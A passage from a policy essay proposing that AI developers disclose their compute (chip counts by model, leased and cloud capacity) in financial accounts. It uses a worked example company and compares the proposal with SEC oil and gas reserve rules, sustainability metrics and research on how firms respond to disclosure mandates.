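| Cloud contract to 2029 | Amazon Trainium2 | 100,000 | Jan 2025 | None | None | 65.6 | 87 |
| Less: rented to a customer | Nvidia H100 | (5,000) | | | | (5.0) | (7) |
| **Can use** | | 445,000 | | 7.1 | 5.55 | 861.9 | 756 |
| Delivered, not switched on | Nvidia GB300 | 20,000 | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50.6 later | 0 |

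Larkfield adds that its largest training network is the cluster of 150,000 GB200s. Research and training took 45 per cent of its chip-hours in the quarter, serving customers took 48 per cent, and 7 per cent went unused.

### What the shorter versions would miss

An outsider who had only one of the shorter versions would have to convert it using general prices and ratios. The table uses $40,000 for an H100, $19,800 per H100e for anything bought in 2026, and 900 H100e per megawatt.

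| Version | What Larkfield publishes | Outsider's estimate (H100e) | Share of what Larkfield can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net book value | $6.55bn | 331,000 | 38% |
| Cost by year | $1.6bn from 2024, $5.5bn from 2026 | 318,000 | 37% |
| IT power of owned and leased chips | 364 MW | 328,000 | 38% |
| Count of owned and leased chips | 200,000 chips, by model | 422,000 | 49% |
| Full note | The table above | 862,000 | 100% |

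Three of these estimates are wrong even though they agree to within 4 per cent, and an estimator who had all three might take that agreement as confirmation. Net book value counts the H100s at half their cost and includes chips that aren't running. The cost-by-year estimate treats Google's cheaper chips as if they were Blackwells. The power estimate uses a ratio typical of older fleets.

The chip count is exact for the hardware on Larkfield's books, but it omits cloud capacity, which is half of the compute Larkfield can use.

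Even so, the shortest version of the rule would be an improvement for some companies. Alphabet's accounts leave the net book value of its servers and network equipment uncertain by nearly $100 billion. A separate asset class would remove that uncertainty and exclude ordinary servers. Splitting the cost by year of purchase would let an estimator apply the right year's price and would reveal old chips with no book value. Only a count of chips by model would account for the difference between Google's costs and Nvidia's prices.

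### What two readers could learn from it

An investor would probably notice first that 44 per cent of Larkfield's capacity comes from a 90-day contract that either side can end. At $3 an hour for each chip, the rent is $3.9 billion a year, but Larkfield is committed to only about $1.0 billion of it. Larkfield could therefore cut costs quickly if demand fell, but it could also lose this capacity within a quarter if a rival outbid it.

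Larkfield may take a loss on its H100s, because it carries them at about twice what they are worth at today's prices. The 20,000 idle GB300s will also add about $170 million a year to depreciation once they are in service.

The largest network matters most to a regulator. At 35 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, that cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about nine days. The regulator could also compare Larkfield's note with the supplier's, which should list 150,000 GB200s rented to Larkfield. If the two notes differed, it would know which companies to question. It couldn't tell from Larkfield's note which model the company is training or when the training will finish.

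### Oil companies already publish barrels

An oil company's drilling costs are a poor guide to how much oil it found, since a cheap well can tap a large field. American rules therefore require companies to report physical quantities as well as dollars. The SEC adopted the first version of its oil and gas accounting rules in 1978.

eCFR's *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Oil and Gas Producing Activities* contains the current rule, and much of it carries over to chips. Companies must state their proved reserves every year, with developed and undeveloped reserves on separate lines, as the draft separates running chips from those awaiting power. A company that converts gas into barrels of oil equivalent must disclose the basis of the conversion, and one whose material reserves stay undeveloped for five years or more must explain why. Companies report both gross wells, which are all the wells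 they have a stake in, and net wells, which are the sum of their fractional shares. Reporting both would suit a cluster owned by a joint venture. Companies committed to deliver fixed quantities must also describe the supplies that others will deliver to them under long-term contracts, which is similar to a line for rented compute.

In the best-known failure of reserve reporting, Shell removed 3.9 billion barrels, about a fifth, from its proved reserves in January 2004. The SEC later put the overstatement in the company's 2002 filing at 4.47 billion barrels, or 23 per cent, and Shell paid $120 million to settle. The difficulty was deciding which oil was certain enough to call proved. A chip count should be much more accurate because nobody has to estimate how many chips stand in a hall, but it would be least reliable where it depends on how companies interpret words such as "running" and "can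 use".

The oil rule also doesn't require an outside check. A company must describe its internal controls and the qualifications of the person in charge of the estimate. It has to file a third party's report only if it tells investors that a third party prepared or audited the figures. The SEC's *Oil and Gas Reporting Modernization* explains that the rule no longer specifies which technology companies must use to establish reserves, so they have to describe what they used.

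Rules like this also become outdated. According to Marcum's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting Rules*, the 2009 reform of those rules was the first revision in 26 years. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and will be outdated long before it is 26 years old. Requiring companies to report the raw number of chips of each model guards against this, because readers can reconvert the counts into whatever unit they prefer.

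### A software metric that nobody has pinned down

The industry standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) come closer to covering compute. The software and IT services standard includes "data processing capacity" and the percentage outsourced. The draft for comment from the ISSB (2022), the international sustainability board that now maintains these standards, let companies report in whatever unit they normally track, such as mainframe service units, millions of instructions per second, millions of floating-point operations per second or compute cycles. This wording probably still stands, since Grant Thornton's *ISSB publishes amendments to enhance international applicability of SASB Standards* reports that later changes were not meant to alter the standards' structure or intent.

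Two companies could therefore both satisfy the metric with numbers that aren't comparable. The word "outsourced" is also ambiguous. Larkfield's outsourced share is 52 per cent if the word covers only cloud contracts, and 78 per cent if it also covers leased chips.

The metric is also only loosely binding. Companies that use the international sustainability standards must consider the SASB set, which the IFRS Foundation's *Using ISSB Industry-based Guidance when applying ISSB Standards* (2025) describes as a source of guidance. In the United States its use is voluntary. Companies also adapt such metrics to suit themselves. Oracle's *SASB Content Index*, for example, lists energy in megawatt-hours where the standard asks for gigajoules, and water in gallons where it asks for cubic metres. Those units are easy to convert, but a company's own unit of compute wouldn't be.

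Figures that companies volunteer have a different weakness, because companies can stop publishing them. CoreWeave gave a GPU count for 2024 but none for 2025. Epoch AI notes that Meta announced a goal in January 2024 of having the equivalent of 600,000 H100-generation chips by the end of that year, but never confirmed whether it met it.

### Who could impose it

FASB could require the note in American accounts, as it has a precedent in oil and gas. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Module 3 SEC Guidance for Reserves Reporting* (2024) lists a January 2010 update that aligned FASB's oil and gas standard with the SEC's rule. Putting quantities in the notes doesn't guarantee an audit, however. Oil and gas companies, for example, label their reserve tables "unaudited". FASB already has a research project on data infrastructure. Cohn (2026), in *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual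 reporting*, reports that in July its chair was planning new projects and expected a half-yearly reporting option, which would make the note less timely.

*The SEC* could act through Regulation S-K, which contains the oil rule, and it already has the Gillis petition. It has no deadline for answering petitions and must by law weigh how its rules affect competition. Its rules carry a strong sanction because shareholders can sue over misleading filings. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026), in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, count at least two such class actions against Oracle in early 2026 over what it told investors about AI infrastructure spending and borrowing.

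*The IASB* could reach Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax. Its simplest step would be to require companies to disclose their fully depreciated equipment, which it now only encourages. The ISSB could tighten the software metric, but it has other priorities. *ISSB plans nature-related disclosure proposals* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's next draft, on nature, was due in October.

*A legislature* is the only one of these bodies that could bind a private American developer such as OpenAI. California did something similar for emissions with its 2023 climate law, SB 253, which covers public and private American companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion.

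### Are securities rules only for investors?

A company that opposed the rule would probably argue that the SEC exists to protect investors, not to track dangerous technology. The history of the oil rule weakens that argument. PocketLaw's *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Oil and Gas Producing Activities* gives the full title of Regulation S-K, which names the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 alongside the two main securities laws. Congress passed that act after the 1973 oil embargo, and one section required the SEC to ensure that oil producers kept accounts consistent enough to support a national energy database, which the government wanted so it could learn how much oil the country had.

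In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made listed mine owners include safety violations in their SEC reports, and made manufacturers investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in central Africa. A federal appeals court later ruled that one part of the minerals rule, which required companies to describe products as not found to be "conflict free", was compelled speech, and struck it down. A compute rule should therefore require numbers and avoid labels such as "frontier" or "high-risk".

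Without an instruction from Congress, the SEC would have a weaker legal case for a compute rule. It justified its 2024 climate rules by investors' needs, opponents sued at once, and in March 2025 the agency stopped defending them. A compute rule would have to be justified by investors' needs alone. Most of the draft note could be, since obsolescence, idle equipment and contracts that lapse in 90 days all affect profit. Requiring companies to disclose the size of their largest training network is much harder to justify that way, and a regulator that wanted this figure would need a law.

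### What companies did when earlier rules arrived

Companies have used the room for judgement that disclosure rules left them. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, used confidential US Census data on individual plants to group each company's plants by industry and check whether the company reported each group as a separate segment. Companies were more likely to combine a group with a larger segment when separate figures would have helped rivals or exposed managers to criticism, and where the segment rules were looser.

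Some companies respond to a disclosure rule by leaving the market it covers. From 1999, a rule required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an American market for shares in small companies, to file accounts with the SEC. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the market. Companies that were already filing gained, because their shares became easier to trade.

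Some companies respond to disclosure rules by never going public. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, studied a 2012 law that eased disclosure for most companies going public and let them submit draft filings confidentially. Allowing for market conditions, they found about 21 more listings a year, a rise of 25 per cent. The largest increase was among drug and biotechnology companies, which lose most when rivals read their plans. AI developers also have much to lose in this way.

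Some companies stay just below a threshold to avoid the rules that apply above it. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found clusters of companies whose publicly traded shares were worth slightly less than the amount that triggered extra rules. From this clustering, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value. They concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American listed companies.

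Disclosure can also change how companies spend their money. Congress moved mine safety records into SEC reports when they were already on a government website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could test the effect of adding them to financial reports in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. They compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners didn't. Citations and injuries fell by more than a tenth in the first group, and labour productivity fell by about 1 per cent. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Jayaraman and Wu (2019) found that after a 1998 rule made American companies report more detailed segments, the affected companies' investment followed their share prices less closely, which suggests that managers were learning less from the market.

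None of these studies involved compute. Filing costs are trivial for the largest AI companies, so we can infer little about Alphabet from the evidence on small companies leaving a market. The findings on rivals and on loose definitions seem much more relevant. Shareholders might also start to compare H100e totals and press companies with low totals to buy more, which a regulator worried about an AI race would not want.

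### Ways around the rule, and how to draft against them

*Moving chips into financing vehicles.* If the rule covered only net book value, Larkfield could cut its reported figure by 38 per cent by selling its GB300s to a financing vehicle and renting them back for three years. Line 3 of the draft addresses this by counting chips according to who uses them, regardless of who owns them or consolidates the vehicle. The oil rule exempts certain partnerships and joint ventures that run drilling programmes, a gap that a compute rule shouldn't copy.

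A rule based on use would require Larkfield to get the model and number of chips from its landlord or cloud supplier, and some cloud contracts don't promise particular chips. The supplier might also object that its customers' filings reveal its chip inventory.

*Shortening contracts.* A developer could replace a three-year lease with 90-day terms, which removes the asset and nearly all the commitment. The draft counts capacity regardless of contract length, so this alone would not lower the reported figure. But the developer could end the contract just before the reporting date. If Larkfield gave back its GB200s 12 days before the end of a 92-day quarter, the closing figure would omit all 379,500 H100e. If the rule also required the quarter's average, that figure would include about 330,000 of them. Developers would have to keep a running log of capacity, though cloud invoices already contain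 most of it.

*Swapping capacity.* Telecoms companies in the late 1990s sold one another space on their networks and counted the proceeds towards growth. Connor and colleagues describe the case of Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC alleged that the company's filings had not adequately disclosed that some of these deals were reciprocal. Global Crossing settled a shareholder lawsuit for $325 million. Two AI developers could likewise rent each other 50,000 chips and both claim a bigger fleet. Subtracting capacity rented to others cancels the effect, provided that both companies define renting the same way.

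A company could keep its older GPUs out of the reported AI hardware by describing them as general-purpose servers. A rule could prevent this by defining AI hardware by speed, for example as any processor with at least a fifth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, or 396 trillion operations a second. That would include the A100 but narrowly exclude Google's TPU v5e, which reaches 393 trillion. Lowering the threshold far enough would begin to include ordinary server processors. Chip designers also adjust their products to such thresholds. After the United States restricted exports in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them outside the limits. Somebody would have to update a list of models every year, and companies would lobby over it.

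A company could avoid a threshold of 10,000 H100e by splitting into affiliates with 9,000 each. Adding up the compute of all entities under common control easily solves this when one parent owns them. Doing so is harder when the affiliates are linked through a founder or a shared investor.

*Staying private.* Only legislation can fully close this gap, by applying the duty to any developer above a given size. The cost would fall on companies that never asked the public for money, some of them small. A cheaper measure is line 4, which would make a listed supplier name its large customers. If Microsoft or Oracle had to do so, OpenAI's main clusters would appear in public filings even if OpenAI stayed private. Developers that rent from private cloud companies would still not appear. But a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has strong reasons to go public whatever the notes must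 disclose, so the developers most likely to stay private are probably smaller ones and those with state backing or a rich owner.

### Would it harm competition or security?

The strongest evidence that publication can hurt customers comes from the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual companies charged, hoping to sharpen competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, apparently because sellers could now see who was undercutting them. A few companies own most rentable AI chips, so a disclosure rule could have a similar effect there.

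The draft note would reveal chip prices. Dividing cost by number gives $50,000 for each of Larkfield's GB300s, and the same division would reveal the discounts of 5 to 10 per cent that the largest buyers get from Nvidia. One fix is to publish the number of chips by model but only the total cost for each year. An outsider could then work out a price only for a year when the company bought a single model. However, a regulator would have to ask for the company's invoices to check its reported count of any one model.

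Rivals could also use disclosed supplier names and notice periods to identify contracts they might poach. A rule could let companies report notice periods in broad bands, such as under six months, with little loss of useful information.

For security, the draft rule leaves out addresses, network layouts and training schedules, and a reported total would reveal little that companies don't already publish. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster on the company's own engineering blog.

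Rounding would limit what rivals learned from the split between research and other uses. If Alphabet reported only that Google DeepMind's share of running chips was between 45 and 55 per cent, and Epoch AI's figure of 3.42 million H100e running was right, DeepMind would have had between 1.5 million and 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, a much narrower range than the outside estimate gives. That would give competitors only a rough figure, but it would usually be accurate enough for a monitor to rank DeepMind against OpenAI.

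Companies could report the size of their largest network to a regulator in confidence, with the same auditor checking it. For anything more sensitive, the rule could copy an exemption from the oil rule, which lets a company omit a country's reserves if that country's government prohibits their disclosure (eCFR). This would meet a genuine national security objection, but it would also let any government hide its developers' compute by forbidding them to report it.
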